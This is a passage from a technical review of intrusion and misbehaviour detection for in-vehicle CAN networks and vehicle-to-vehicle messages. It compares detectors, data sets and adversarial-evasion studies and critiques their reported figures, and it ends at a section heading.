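AERO's sharp drop on CarDS suggests that a detector's design, as well as its trained model, can fail on a new network. An expert has to choose which payload bytes AERO reads on each network, and none of the four versions that Kim and Jeong trained on CarDS scored above 0.6239. However, the network may not explain the whole drop, because the attacks also differ. TOW-IDS contains mostly floods, replays and injected packets, while CarDS has many network scans.

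X-SPUR's lead on TOW-IDS is doubtful. Its AUC averaged 0.9939 over five repeat runs, below AERO's. It also missed 15.8% of the windows with injected video frames, while AERO missed 2.4%.

Its false-positive rate was 0.81%, with a threshold chosen using the test labels. At the data set's average of 1,973 windows a second, that is about 57,000 falsely flagged windows an hour. Neighbouring windows share nine of their ten packets, and two video streams caused 61% of the errors, so there would be far fewer separate incidents.

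The model has 98.5 million parameters, about 340 times as many as AERO. On a Jetson AGX Orin, a powerful embedded computer, it processed 228 windows a second, less than an eighth of what TOW-IDS requires. Judging one window in every 12 packets and shortening the input reduced the load enough for the Orin to keep up, and lowered the AUC only to 0.9962. The full version of smoothing adds a further delay because it has to wait for later packets, with a median wait of 466 ms on TOW-IDS.

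### Switches that can block traffic

Switched networks also make it possible to respond to an attack. In software-defined networking, a central controller sets the forwarding rules for all the switches and can change them at any time. *SDN-Based False Data Detection With Its Mitigation and Machine Learning Robustness* (Dang, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2025) puts a detector in such a controller. The detector uses a long short-term memory network to classify 20 decoded signals related to braking, steering and the engine. If it finds false data, the controller rewrites the rules to redirect the suspicious traffic.

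On average, sending a message took 5.4 ms, detection took 1.6 ms and changing the rules took 0.8 ms. These times exclude the wait for data. The detector classifies ten-second windows of traffic, and a new window starts every second, so an attack could last up to about a second before the next result.

The best version was 99.47% accurate on ordinary test data, but the test was fairly artificial. Dang and colleagues took an attack-free CAN recording from a Kia Soul and made random changes to 11 signals, keeping each value within its normal range. Such changes can break the usual links between signals, which makes them easier to detect than carefully chosen false readings.

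### Retraining before each update

A carmaker knows in advance what an update will change, so it can run the new software in test cars, record the traffic, retrain the detector and send out the update and detector together. The retraining takes place outside the car, and the carmaker controls the recordings, so an intruder has little chance to influence them.

A carmaker can't record every combination of optional features, since ten features that customers can choose independently give 1,024 combinations. It can instead store a separate model for each identifier and install only those that a particular car needs, but this doesn't cover relationships between signals. The carmaker also can't foresee every repair.

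*Advanced Analytics for Connected Cars Cyber Security* (2017) proposes a way to avoid much of the retraining. A rule-based program in the car translates raw traffic into events, and a model on a server learns from the events alone. Hard braking, for example, would remain the same event if the brake frame's format changed. But somebody still has to update the translation rules, and the model can't detect an attack that produces no event.

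### Learning in the car: CAN-ODTL

Rajapaksha's CAN-ODTL continues training while the car is in use. Its neural network predicts each identifier from the five before it and the five after it. The detector counts an identifier as suspicious if the network gave it a very low probability, and raises an alarm when more than 1% of the identifiers in a 100 ms window are suspicious.

Training a whole neural network is too much work for a small computer, so CAN-ODTL uses transfer learning, reusing most of a trained network for a new task. Rajapaksha first trained the network on a laptop with 3 million frames from the ROAD data set. A Raspberry Pi then retrained only the last layer with 2 million more. Retraining only that layer was about as accurate as retraining every layer, provided the first training set was large enough.

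Before the retraining, the detector caught all the attack windows in the test but also flagged 6.6% to 21.3% of the harmless ones, depending on the attack recording. Afterwards it still caught all the attacks and flagged at most 0.1% of the harmless windows. At 36,000 windows an hour, that reduces false alarms from at least about 2,400 an hour to at most 36.

Retraining used 45% of the Raspberry Pi's processor and 157 MB of memory. The Pi handled about 1,600 frames a second, but the car sends 2,500. Rajapaksha suggests storing the 900 left over, which takes 75 kB, but the backlog grows by that amount every second and would reach 3.2 million frames, or about 270 MB, after an hour. The Pi has 8 GB, so it could store the backlog and process it while the car is parked, but an ordinary ECU could not store that much.

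Detection was also slightly too slow, taking 125 ms for every 100 ms of traffic, so an hour of traffic would take 75 minutes to process. Rajapaksha later ran an improved version in a real car alongside a payload detector. Together they had a latency of 25 ms and a detection rate above 99% on 23 attacks.

CAN-ODTL was retrained on more examples from the same car, and Rajapaksha assumes that the pattern of identifiers stays constant over time. The experiment therefore shows that retraining can fill gaps in what a detector has learned, but not that it can adapt the detector to an update. Adapting is harder because the detector has to unlearn patterns that no longer hold.

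### Keeping hostile traffic out of the training data

A detector that learns from live traffic may learn to treat an intruder's frames as normal. In Rajapaksha's experiments, a small share of forged frames in the training data weakened the detector. CAN-ODTL therefore filters the traffic before learning from it, removing frames whose identifiers the car has never used and discarding any minute of traffic in which the ratios between the identifiers' counts look unusual.

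Both rules would also reject a genuine update. In the invented example, the speed frame becomes two and a half times as frequent relative to other frames, so the filter would probably discard every minute of the new traffic and the detector would never adapt. The filter would also remove any identifier the update added. The carmaker would have to send new filter settings with each update, and it could send a retrained detector instead.

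Authentication is a better way to tell a harmless change from an attack. *On the Robustness of Signal Characteristic-Based Sender Identification* suggests updating voltage profiles only with frames that carry a valid authentication code, so that the detector can safely learn a sender's new voltage even after a sudden change. This works well for voltage fingerprints but helps less with payloads, because a hijacked ECU can attach a valid code to false data.

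### Learning across a fleet

In federated learning, each vehicle trains a shared model on its own traffic and sends the server only model updates, not the raw data. If one vehicle has already trained on traffic that reflects a software or network change, its updates could help other vehicles handle the same change.

Gyftodimos and colleagues built their detector this way. All participants share its transformer and train only the boosted trees on their own data. In each round:

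1. The server sends out the current collection of trees.
2. Each participant measures the errors that the collection makes on its own data and trains new trees to correct them.
3. It returns the new trees with a score from its own validation data.
4. The server adds the best ones to the collection.

Over three rounds, the average squared error on validation data fell from 0.035 to 0.024. Test accuracy was 88% for one participant and 89% for the other. But the squared error on test data was 0.13, more than five times the final validation error, and the paper doesn't explain the gap.

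The two participants were groups of ECUs in a single recording, not separate cars. The recording came from OTIDS, a data set that the Oak Ridge team advises against using. Each participant needed labelled attacks, which a car on the road wouldn't have, and Gyftodimos and colleagues didn't measure the method's overhead on an ECU. Since participants score their own contributions, a hijacked car might be able to pass off a harmful contribution as useful.

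*FedLiTeCAN* describes another federated transformer, which takes up 0.40 MB and was 98.5% accurate across several CAN data sets. It would fit in some automotive microcontrollers, but its accuracy on these data sets is weak evidence of how well it would work after an update.

The large cloud model in *CANMentor* also helps train the small detectors in the cars. When a detector's confidence in its result for a window is low, the car changes a fixed share of the bits to hide the original data and sends the altered copy to the cloud. It also sends a few randomly chosen windows to catch errors the detector made with high confidence. The cloud model's outputs then become training targets for the detector. This training raised the class-averaged F1 score by up to 25% on ROAD and 21% on Car-Hacking, relative to the earlier scores.

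The cars in that experiment all ran the same software but had encountered different attacks. After a software update, the teacher would be out of date too, and its mistakes could spread to every car that learns from it. The carmaker would need to retrain the teacher first.

### The missing before-and-after test

There appears to be no public recording of a car's traffic before and after a real software update, so nobody outside the industry can test these methods on one. The nearest equivalent is the voltage data in *On the Robustness of Signal Characteristic-Based Sender Identification*, which includes a long break for repairs that changed the signals. Researchers can use it to study how voltage fingerprints change over time, but not what happens when identifiers, intervals or payloads change.

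Researchers who study ordinary computer networks have better data for testing how detectors handle change. *Shift Detection and Adaptation for Network Intrusion Detection* (Mousavipour, Dimanchev and Ghaderi, 2025) used three data sets recorded over long periods to test a detector that identifies changes in traffic and labels the new data automatically. Its F1 was up to 11.72% higher than that of methods that rely on manual labeling.

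A comparable test for cars would need the same car on the same routes with the old and new software. Researchers could train a detector on the old traffic, count its false alarms per hour on the new traffic, and measure how much driving it needs to recover. They would also have to repeat the attacks after the update, because an outdated detector may miss more of them. Recordings from many updates would show how often the problem arises, since a new map or radio menu may leave the CAN traffic unchanged. Carmakers could make these recordings fairly easily when they test new software before release.

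## How does detection differ for messages between vehicles?

Unlike most CAN payloads, V2V messages have public formats, so a receiver can read every field. A valid signature doesn't guarantee that the content is true, so the receiver also has to judge whether the reported movement is plausible, which is called misbehaviour detection. *Misbehaviour Reporting service* (2026), a specification from the European telecommunications standards body ETSI, counts faulty vehicles as misbehaving too. A false position from a broken sensor can mislead other cars as badly as a deliberate one.

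### Range, speed, consistency and overlap

ETSI sorts plausibility checks by what the receiver compares the message with:

| Compared with | Example of an implausible message |
|---|---|
| Fixed limits | A speed too high for that type of vehicle |
| Earlier messages from the same sender | A change of position that doesn't fit the speed |
| A map | A position inside a building |
| The receiver's own sensors | A position that disagrees with the radar |
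| Messages from other senders | Two vehicles in the same place |

Suppose a parked car accepts reported positions up to 300 m away on a straight road. Another vehicle is driving away from it at 30 m/s (108 km/h) and sends ten messages a second, so its position should change by 3 m from one message to the next. After two honest messages, it starts adding 50 m to its true position:

| Time | Reported position | Speed implied by the change | Speed check |
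|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 s | 200 m | None yet | Nothing to compare |
| 0.1 s | 203 m | 30 m/s | Plausible |
| 0.2 s | 256 m | 530 m/s | Implausible |
| 0.3 s | 259 m | 30 m/s | Plausible, but still 50 m wrong |

The speed check detects only the jump. The range check flags the vehicle at 1.7 s, when it reports a position of 301 m but is actually at 251 m. A vehicle correctly reporting 301 m would also fail this check if its signal carried that far.

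Consistency checks apply the same idea to other fields. If the reported speed fell from 30 to 20 m/s between two messages, the vehicle would be braking at 100 m/s², about ten times as hard as a car can. An overlap check compares the positions reported by different senders. If an honest car in the same lane reported 260 m at 0.3 s, the centres of the two cars would be only a metre apart. At least one position must be wrong, but the check doesn't identify which.

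The right limit for the speed check depends on how often messages arrive. If one position is a metre too far back and the next a metre too far forward, the implied speed is wrong by 20 m/s at ten messages a second, but by only 2 m/s at one a second. Braking causes a larger discrepancy when messages arrive less often. If a car brakes at 6 m/s², its speed differs from the implied speed by 0.3 m/s at ten messages a second and by 3 m/s at one.

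A receiver can also estimate the sender's distance from the strength of the radio signal. *From Trust Scores to Driver Decisions* (2026) describes a check that rejects a message if the reported distance differs from this estimate by more than a set percentage. With a tolerance of 30%, for example, if the estimate is 100 m, the check accepts any reported distance from 70 to 130 m. The receiver doesn't penalise the sender of a rejected message, because measurement noise led an earlier version to distrust honest vehicles. The check doesn't work on forwarded messages, because their signal comes from the vehicle that relayed them.

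### VeReMi and its successors

Van der Heijden, Lukaseder and Kargl (2018), in *VeReMi*, published the first public data set for comparing these detectors. They simulated 100 seconds of traffic in Luxembourg 225 times, with different traffic densities, shares of attackers and kinds of false position. They then tested four simple checks, three of which did well against at least one attack:

| False position | Range check | Speed check | Minimum-movement check |
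|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed point | Good | Poor | Good |
| True position plus a fixed offset of 292 m | Depends on where the vehicles are | Fails | Fails |
| Random point in the area | Good | Good | Fails |
| True position plus a random offset | Weak | Good with a strict limit | Fails |
| Last position, repeated as if the vehicle had stopped | Weak | Good with a strict limit | Good, especially in dense traffic |

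The fourth check, which flags vehicles that first appear close by instead of approaching from a distance, never performed best. Against the fixed offset, the minimum-movement check had a precision of 30% in dense traffic. Since 30% of the vehicles were attackers, flagging messages at random would have been just as precise. The speed check also flagged honest cars braking for traffic lights, partly because the simulated vehicles sent only one message a second.

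A check can also work well for one receiver and badly for another. If an attacker always claims to be at a certain junction, cars far from the junction can reject the claim as out of range, but cars near it can't. The range and speed checks fail in different situations, so van der Heijden and colleagues recommend combining them.

Kamel, Ansari and colleagues (2020) built F2MD, an open-source framework that simulates false messages, runs plausibility checks and learned detectors on them, and sends reports to a simulated authority. F2MD produced the second version of the VeReMi dataset. Hermann, Remmers and colleagues (2026) released the third version in *VeReMi NextGen*.

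| Data set | Simulated traffic | Kinds of misbehaviour | Share of attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| VeReMi (2018) | Luxembourg | 5, all false positions | 10% to 30% |
| VeReMi Extension (2020) | Luxembourg, with sensor errors | 19, including false speeds, delays and fake identities | 30% |
| VeReMi NextGen (2026) | Ingolstadt, town and motorway, with sensor errors | 15, including false headings and accelerations | 20% |

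NextGen also includes cautious, normal and aggressive drivers, and takes its training and test data from different areas. Hermann and colleagues report that its attacks are harder to detect than those in the Extension. But according to VeReMi's *Datasets*, the project's own comparison, only the 2018 version records signal strength, so researchers can't use the Extension or NextGen to test distance estimates based on signal strength.

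### A thousand messages a second

If a car has 100 neighbours and each sends ten messages a second, it receives 1,000 messages a second. That many neighbours is plausible on a busy six-lane motorway. If the radio range is 300 m in both directions, 100 neighbours works out to one car every 36 m in each lane.

Most traffic is lighter. In the densest VeReMi simulations, the average vehicle received about 1,000 messages in 100 seconds, or ten a second. Each neighbour sent one message a second, so the vehicle had about ten neighbours in radio contact. Van der Heijden and colleagues put the number of neighbours at roughly 100, apparently by mistake. The busiest vehicle received 5,468 messages, so it probably had about 55 neighbours. If each neighbour sent ten messages a second and none were lost, the average vehicle would receive about 100 a second and the busiest about 550.

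At 1,000 messages a second, half the rate of a busy CAN bus, the receiver has one millisecond for each message. But it also has to verify a signature in that time, which a CAN detector doesn't. The plausibility checks themselves take little computation. Even comparing every new position with those of the 99 other neighbours takes only 99,000 comparisons a second.

### Changing pseudonyms

Each time a vehicle switches to another pseudonymous certificate, it looks like a new vehicle to the receiver, which has no earlier messages to compare. The speed check doesn't work on the first message, and a classifier that needs ten messages takes about a second to collect them. A check for vehicles that suddenly appear nearby may flag a legitimate car that has just changed its pseudonym.

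The loss is small for detectors that need little history. If a vehicle changes its pseudonym every five minutes, it sends 3,000 messages under each one, and the first ten are 0.3% of them. Detectors that build up trust in a sender over a long period lose much more. A receiver that ignores a misbehaving vehicle may also start accepting its messages again after the vehicle changes its pseudonym.

Because a vehicle holds several valid certificates, an intruder who controls it may be able to pose as several vehicles at once. This is called a Sybil attack. Each fake vehicle can move plausibly and pass the speed check, but its reported position may overlap with a real car or be somewhere the receiver's radar detects nothing.

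### Reports to a central authority

A receiver can ignore a misbehaving vehicle, but only a central authority can exclude it from the whole network. Under ETSI's specification, the receiver sends this authority a report that contains the suspicious message, its certificate and the checks it failed. For a speed check, the report needs at least two messages from the same sender. The signatures prove who sent them, and the authority can repeat the check. It can't verify a reading from the reporting car's own radar this way, so it has to decide how far to trust that car.

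The authority may have the vehicle's certificates revoked, so that other vehicles ignore its messages, or have it refused new certificates. A software update is also possible, and seems more suitable for a faulty car.

This process is too slow to prevent a collision. The car doesn't wait for a decision, and it stores its reports until it has a connection, which may be at home, at a charging station or in a garage. ETSI's specification doesn't cover the car's immediate reaction. ETSI also says cars should not send repeated reports about the same event, because storage and transmission capacity are limited.

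Pseudonyms also complicate the investigation. ETSI requires a report format that doesn't let the authority link a vehicle's short-term and long-term identities. Ten reports about ten pseudonyms could therefore concern ten different vehicles or the same one, and the authority may need help from another part of the certificate system to tell which.

The American counterpart is SAE International's *V2X Misbehavior Reporting* (2024), which specifies a general report format and describes the system around it. ETSI's 2026 version includes SAE's data format for reports on basic safety messages, so the two standards are at least partly compatible.

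### Learned classifiers and missing data

Learned classifiers can combine weak signs that separate checks would treat as harmless. *Knowledge Transfer for Collaborative Misbehavior Detection in Untrusted Vehicular Environments* (2024) uses six fields from each message: time, pseudonym, position, speed, acceleration and heading. The VeReMi data it used came without labels, so the researchers labeled it by comparing each transmitted value with the true one. Realistic sensor errors make honest values slightly wrong too, so NextGen labels a message as hostile only if the error exceeds a set size.

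Messages also get lost and sensors fail, which leaves gaps in the data. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Misbehavior Detection Under Partially Observable V2X Data*, from September 2026, tests a detector designed for such gaps. It runs on a computer near the road and judges each step from a window of recent messages and its own earlier verdicts. In training, it receives a reward for each correct verdict and a penalty for each mistake, with a larger penalty for a missed attack. It learns the long-term value Q of giving verdict a in situation s:

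Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here r is the reward, s′ is the next situation and a′ is a possible verdict in that situation. The learning rate α sets the size of each correction, and γ sets the weight given to later rewards. The detector then chooses whichever verdict, genuine or misbehaving, has the higher Q.

The researchers compared it with boosted trees on VeReMi data. These are the F1 scores with complete data and with 20% of the values removed at random:

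| Misbehaviour | Reinforcement learning, complete | Reinforcement learning, 20% missing | Boosted trees, complete | Boosted trees, 20% missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position that never changes | 0.98 | 0.58 | 0.88 | 0.59 |
| Position with a fixed offset | 0.98 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| Random position | 0.97 | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.60 |
| Random speed | 1.00 | 0.77 | 0.98 | 0.80 |
| Late messages | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.55 | 0.41 |

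The paper concludes that reinforcement learning consistently does better when data are missing, but the table shows two exceptions. With 20% of the values missing, the boosted trees do slightly better for random speeds and for positions that never change. The trees' F1 scores may also be lower than necessary, because the researchers set them to favour recall over precision.

Simulated intruders who exploited the gaps also escaped the new detector more often, in 58% to 78% of attempts, compared with at most 35% for the boosted trees. In a different test, in which intruders suppressed part of the data themselves, reinforcement learning performed better, with an F1 of 0.93 against 0.83 at the highest intensity.

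### CARdea: a quick check and a remote classifier

*CARdea* (Pesé, Tabaddor and colleagues, 2026) divides detection between the car and a remote computer. The car predicts each position from the previous position and velocity, and calculates speed from the change in position and acceleration from the change in speed. If a reported value differs too much from the calculated one, the car flags the message.

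The car then looks at blocks of ten messages from the same sender. For speed, it accepts a block with no flagged messages and treats a block with nine or ten as hostile. It sends blocks with one to eight flagged messages to the remote classifier, a random forest of 100 decision trees. Until the result arrives, it treats the block as suspicious if more than half of its messages are flagged.

The test covered 108 hours of simulated traffic in Luxembourg with more than 49,000 vehicles, about 5% of which were attackers. On a Raspberry Pi 3, the check in the car took 0.10 ms. Pesé and colleagues compare this with the 100 ms between messages, but that is the interval for one sender. With 100 neighbours, a message arrives every millisecond, and the check would keep a processor core busy about 10% of the time. If each of the three relationships takes 0.10 ms, the core would be busy about 30% of the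 time, which is still manageable.

The 0.10 ms is inference latency. Most of the detection delay comes from waiting for messages, since a block of ten takes about a second to arrive. The remote classifier adds another 16 ms on a powerful server, plus transmission time. On the Raspberry Pi, the same classifier takes 102 ms, which is far too long for a busy road.

The car forwards between 3% and 18% of blocks, depending on the attack and the relationship checked. Pesé and colleagues estimate that forwarding them uses at most 0.56 kB of mobile data a second. They assume ten messages a second, so the estimate again covers one sender. With 100 neighbours, the maximum would be 56 kB a second, or about 200 MB an hour.

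The paper's headline results are a recall of 95.35% and a false-positive rate of 0.55%. Both measure only the remote classifier's performance on messages from the blocks the car forwarded. The abstract presents them as results for seven attack types, but they are averages over four: fixed values, fixed offsets, random values and random offsets. The lowest recall was 76.5%, for random offsets added to the speed.

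The classifier's true recall may be lower still. In a separate test, a neural network had a reported recall of 50.00%, a false-positive rate of 0.0009% and an F1 of 49.05%. With so few false alarms, that recall should give an F1 of about 67%, unless hostile messages were extremely rare. If the researchers averaged the results for hostile and harmless messages, a detector that never raised an alarm would get close to the reported scores. If the classifier's headline recall is the same kind of average, it caught about 91% of the hostile messages.

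The false-positive rate counts messages, not vehicles, which makes a large difference on the road. The table assumes that the car receives 1,000 messages a second, forwards 10% of them and meets 1,000 vehicles an hour:

| What the 0.55% applies to | False alarms per hour |
|---|---|
| Every message received | 19,800 |
| Forwarded messages (the correct reading) | 1,980 |
| Vehicles | 5.5 |

Many of the 1,980 would probably concern the same few vehicles, so there would be fewer separate incidents. But that total leaves out false alarms from the check in the car. On Sybil and replay attacks, that check wrongly flagged 0.005% of harmless blocks, or 18 false alarms an hour at 100 blocks a second. Elsewhere, Pesé and colleagues give a false-positive rate of about 5.5% for the acceleration check, or 19,800 an hour. It isn't clear whether the 5.5% includes blocks that the car would forward instead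 of rejecting, so the whole system's total is uncertain.

CARdea also has trouble with false positions that stay constant or have a fixed offset. Adding signal strength could raise recall on these by up to 40%, according to Pesé and colleagues. Attacks designed to stay just below the car's limits pass the first check, so the car has to forward every block and dividing the work saves nothing.

### What simulation leaves out

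The simulations contain far more misbehaviour than real roads are likely to. In *VeReMi_Extension*, a labelled version of the 2020 data set, only 59.5% of nearly 3.2 million records are normal. With that mixture, a detector with CARdea's headline rates would have a precision of 99%. If one message in 10,000 were hostile, its precision would fall to 1.7% by Bayes' rule.

Simulated sensor errors may also be more regular than real ones. Real satellite position readings can jump near tall buildings or drift in a tunnel, which may cause extra false alarms. Recordings from real roads would help measure this effect. Lebaku, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity-Focused Anomaly Detection in Connected Autonomous Vehicles Using Machine Learning*, point to the Safety Pilot Model Deployment, a US government project in which about 2,800 vehicles exchanged safety messages. Other researchers have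 used its data for anomaly detection. Lebaku and colleagues tested their own models on ten simulated cars in a single lane.

The VeReMi data sets also can't show what happens after a car accepts a false message. The vehicles in them don't react to attacks, and NextGen adds the attacks only after the simulation has finished.

### When vehicles react to false messages

In November 2026, Gaber, Wahid and colleagues, in *Attack Injection to Vehicle Reactions*, presented a simulation in which received messages change how vehicles drive. It contains 76 attacks in nine groups. In each one-hour run, 374 of the 1,870 vehicles were attackers, and 150 others adjusted their speed in response to messages. The researchers compared a run without attacks, a run for each group and a run that combined all nine. Some of the results:

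| Run | Collisions | Collisions involving a car acting on a false message |
|---|---|---|
| No attacks | 66 | 0 |
| False speeds | 105 | 17 |
| False identities and invented vehicles | 76 | 7 |
| False vehicle sizes | 66 | 0 |
| Flooding | 65 | 0 |
| All nine groups combined | 66 | 7 |

In one collision, a stationary vehicle reported a speed of 46 m/s (166 km/h). The car behind it accelerated in response and hit it two seconds later at 24 km/h. A speed check would probably have caught this, because the reported position should have changed by 46 m between messages.

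Attacks can also cause harm that collision totals don't measure. False vehicle sizes caused no extra collisions, but near misses, in which a collision was less than 1.5 seconds away, rose from 794 to 861.

False messages affected some vehicles indirectly. In the combined run, a stationary attacker claimed to be accelerating, and car A started to move in response. Car A then truthfully reported its movement, which caused car B to accelerate. A plausibility check on car A's messages would have found nothing wrong. To protect car B, a detector would have had to stop car A from acting on the original false message.

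The collision counts are a poor guide to real roads. Even the benign run had 66 collisions in an hour, and Gaber and colleagues had switched off the simulator's safe-speed rule for cars following commands based on messages. They used one traffic scenario with fixed random seeds, so small differences between runs may be due to chance. They also left out message signatures and haven't yet added a detector. With a detector, they could count the collisions it prevents and those it causes, for example when a car rejects a genuine warning of emergency braking.

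## Can an intruder who adapts escape detection?

An intruder who adapts can often escape detection, at least on recorded traffic. In one test, small changes to forged frames increased the share missed by a simple classifier from 2% to 95%. But a changed frame may no longer do what the intruder wanted, and few researchers have checked whether it does.

The tests described so far used attacks that stayed the same regardless of the detector. *AI-Enabled Hardware-in-the-Loop Validation for Automotive Cybersecurity* warns that high accuracy in such tests doesn't show that a detector can withstand an intruder who adapts.

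### Missed attacks and provoked false alarms

An intruder can try to hide an attack by changing the hostile frames so that the detector accepts them as normal. The intruder can also try to cause a false alarm by sending harmless frames that look hostile.

An intruder who provokes alarms can discredit a detector, because people tend to ignore one that often seems wrong. The alarms can also trigger the detector's response. For example, if the detector controls a device that destroys suspicious frames, the intruder may be able to make the car block its own genuine messages. Aloraini, Javed and Rana (2024), in *Adversarial Attacks on Intrusion Detection Systems in In-Vehicle Networks*, consider provoked alarms the greater danger, because the intruder doesn't need a working attack.

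These alarms are partly correct, because there is an intruder on the bus. An analyst who investigated one might find the hijacked ECU. But an automatic response acts on particular frames, and these alarms flag the wrong ones as dangerous.

### How much does the intruder know?

Longari, Cerracchio and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Resilience of Automotive Intrusion Detection Systems to Adversarial Manipulation*, measured how much an intruder gains from knowing the detector. They trained six payload detectors on normal traffic, mostly from an Alfa Romeo Giulia, and altered the hostile frames in several ways. These are the average results for the most effective method:

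| What the intruder has | Fall in recall |
|---|---|
| The detector itself | 31 percentage points |
| Its training data only | 10 percentage points |
| Neither, but recordings from a similar car | 10 percentage points |

An intruder without the detector trains a stand-in and hopes that frames that pass it will also pass the real one. Having the original training data made almost no difference, so keeping the detector secret seems more important than keeping the recordings secret. Keeping it secret is difficult once it is in thousands of cars, because an intruder can buy one and study it. The figure in the last row may be too high, because the "similar car" was the same car. The researchers split its recordings in two and gave the intruder one part.

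The most robust detector was CANdito, an autoencoder that rebuilds 40 frames at a time. Its average recall was 71% against an intruder who knew everything about it, compared with 45% to 49% for four networks that predict the next frame. CANdito was also the most complex of the six, so it probably needs more computing time than the others.

Some attacks went mostly undetected even though the intruder hardly adapted. When the intruder replayed earlier genuine payloads in a masquerade attack, CANdito had a recall of 36% and the prediction networks had recalls of 21% to 27%.

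Whether an intruder can escape detection also depends on their level of access. Serag and colleagues group the intruders assumed in the literature into three kinds: those who control only an ECU's software, those who also control its CAN controller, and those who control its electrical connection as well. They find that some defences look effective only because their designers assumed a weaker intruder. Controlling the CAN controller used to require physical access and special hardware, but researchers have since done it remotely on many ordinary ECUs.

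### Five classifiers and altered payloads

In February 2026, Hossain and Moriano tested five supervised classifiers on attack recordings from ROAD. Four use decision trees and the fifth is a small neural network. All of them judge each frame by its eight payload bytes alone, without its identifier or arrival time. These are the results on unaltered traffic, with 450,554 harmless frames and 14,899 hostile ones:

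| Classifier | False alarms | Missed hostile frames | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 941 | 1,668 | 0.908 |
| Random forest | 951 | 1,659 | 0.908 |
| Extra trees | 929 | 1,683 | 0.907 |
| Boosted trees | 966 | 1,638 | 0.908 |
| Neural network | 384 | 3,781 | 0.845 |

The neural network raised fewer than half as many false alarms as the decision tree but missed 25% of the hostile frames, compared with 11% for the tree.

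Hossain and Moriano then made small changes to the payloads and left the identifiers and lengths alone. They assumed that the intruder fully understood a stand-in neural network. They used this network to calculate the changes and tested the same altered frames on the tree models. The table shows the share of hostile frames missed before and after the larger changes made with the most effective of their three methods:

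| Classifier | Random frames | False speed | Reverse light off | Reverse light on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 0% → 31% | 3% → 45% | 43% → 95% | 2% → 95% |
| Random forest | 0% → 33% | 3% → 53% | 44% → 99.7% | 2% → 93% |
| Extra trees | 0% → 0% | 3% → 19% | 43% → 99.7% | 2% → 50% |
| Boosted trees | 0% → 51% | 3% → 50% | 43% → 99% | 2% → 93% |
| Neural network | 2% → 4% | 25% → 21% | 63% → 86% | 11% → 46% |

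The other two methods had much less effect. In the "reverse light on" attack, for example, the decision tree missed 273 frames both before and after these changes.

Even with the most effective method, the classifiers flagged at most 1.8% of the altered harmless frames, and usually less than 1%. That could still be a nuisance. At a rate of 0.5%, an intruder who sent 100 altered frames a second would trigger a false alarm every two seconds. But users would probably stop trusting these classifiers before any intruder tried this, because at 2,000 frames a second the decision tree would raise about 15,000 false alarms an hour without an attack.

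### Weaknesses in the study

Hossain and Moriano acknowledge that they did not show the altered frames would still cause harm. If a frame carries a false speed of 200 km/h, a small change might make it 199, which is just as false. But a light may depend on a single bit, and the same small change to the byte containing it could switch the light back to its correct state, so the detector would be counted as missing a frame that had become harmless.

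The paper concludes that the manipulation completely defeats the neural network in some cases. This conclusion is based on six altered frames from an attack that reports a false engine temperature. The network missed all six, but it had also missed all 88 hostile frames in the unaltered recording, so the six misses can't be attributed to the changes.

The paper also describes extra trees as the most robust model and says that its share of missed frames generally stays below about 0.6 in every scenario, but the results show a share of 0.997 for "reverse light off". Extra trees did better than the other tree models on random frames, false speeds and "reverse light on", so it may still be the best of the four, but it doesn't offer general protection.

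Some of the published scores are hard to reconcile. With one of the weaker methods, the decision tree's counts for "reverse light on" imply an MCC of about 0.93, but the paper reports 0.12 and 0.10. Hossain and Moriano calculated MCC on a separate test that mixed harmless and hostile frames, which may explain part of the gap.

Changing a payload doesn't affect a detector that doesn't read payloads. The counting rule that Blevins and colleagues tested on ROAD had a recall of 99.2% on fabrication attacks like these, and its recall would be the same on the altered frames if their timing didn't change. An intruder would have to turn the fabrication into a well-timed masquerade to get past both detectors.

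### When evasion removes the harm

Longari and colleagues compared the altered signals with the original attacks and with normal traffic. In some examples, the altered frames passed the detector and still followed the intended false values. In many others, they passed only because the alteration had moved the false values back to roughly what the genuine ECU would have sent, so the result was almost the same as no attack.

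This happened most clearly when an attack changed one signal and left the rest of the payload consistent with normal driving. The detector had learned how the signals relate, so the easiest way to evade it was to restore that relationship. A high evasion rate can therefore exaggerate the danger. A better test would count only frames that evade the detector and still have the intended effect.

The intruder also has little time for the calculations, because the next frame may be due within milliseconds. Longari and colleagues tested whether an intruder could prepare the frames in advance. This worked reliably for only 2 of the 12 identifiers, both of which have values that change slowly. For the other 10, the traffic was rarely close enough to the situation the intruder had prepared for.

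In one group of tests, detectors that did not adapt caught more of the altered attacks than of the originals. The researchers suggest that a poorly informed intruder may make an attack easier to detect by altering it. But recall rose by 12 to 17 points in some of these tests even though the average change to the frames was close to zero, so the altered and original attacks may not have been fully comparable.

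None of these payload studies tested the altered frames in a real car. Longari and colleagues call this their most important limitation, since other ECUs might react to the frames and change the traffic.

### Why do the false-alarm results differ?

Aloraini and colleagues found provoked false alarms much more effective than Hossain and Moriano did. In the study by Aloraini and colleagues, the intruder knows nothing about the detector but has recorded some normal traffic through the car's diagnostic port and used it to train a substitute detector. They tested a simple neural network and MTH-IDS, which uses an anomaly detector to recheck frames that its supervised tree models consider normal. Both detectors caught every flood frame before the manipulation.

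| Detector | Harmless frames flagged, unaltered | Harmless frames flagged, altered | Altered flood frames missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple neural network | 145,186 (14.7%) | 160,060 (16.2%) | 100% |
| MTH-IDS | 226,443 (22.9%) | 517,567 (52.3%) | 0% |

The total in each row is 988,871 harmless frames. MTH-IDS caught every altered flood frame, mainly because its trees classify floods by their identifier, which stayed the same. The altered frames would still cause harm, because a flood blocks the bus whatever its payloads contain.

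Both detectors were unusable before anyone altered a frame. This may be because Aloraini and colleagues trained them on the Car-Hacking data set's attack recordings, made in a parked car, but took the harmless test frames from its recording of a moving one. A detector that already flags normal driving as an attack may need only small changes to the frames to flag more of it. Aloraini and colleagues also allowed larger changes than Hossain and Moriano did. The 52% is therefore a poor estimate of what an intruder could achieve against a well-trained detector, but it shows that a detector can resist evasion and still be easy to trick into raising false alarms.

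### Copying another ECU's fingerprint

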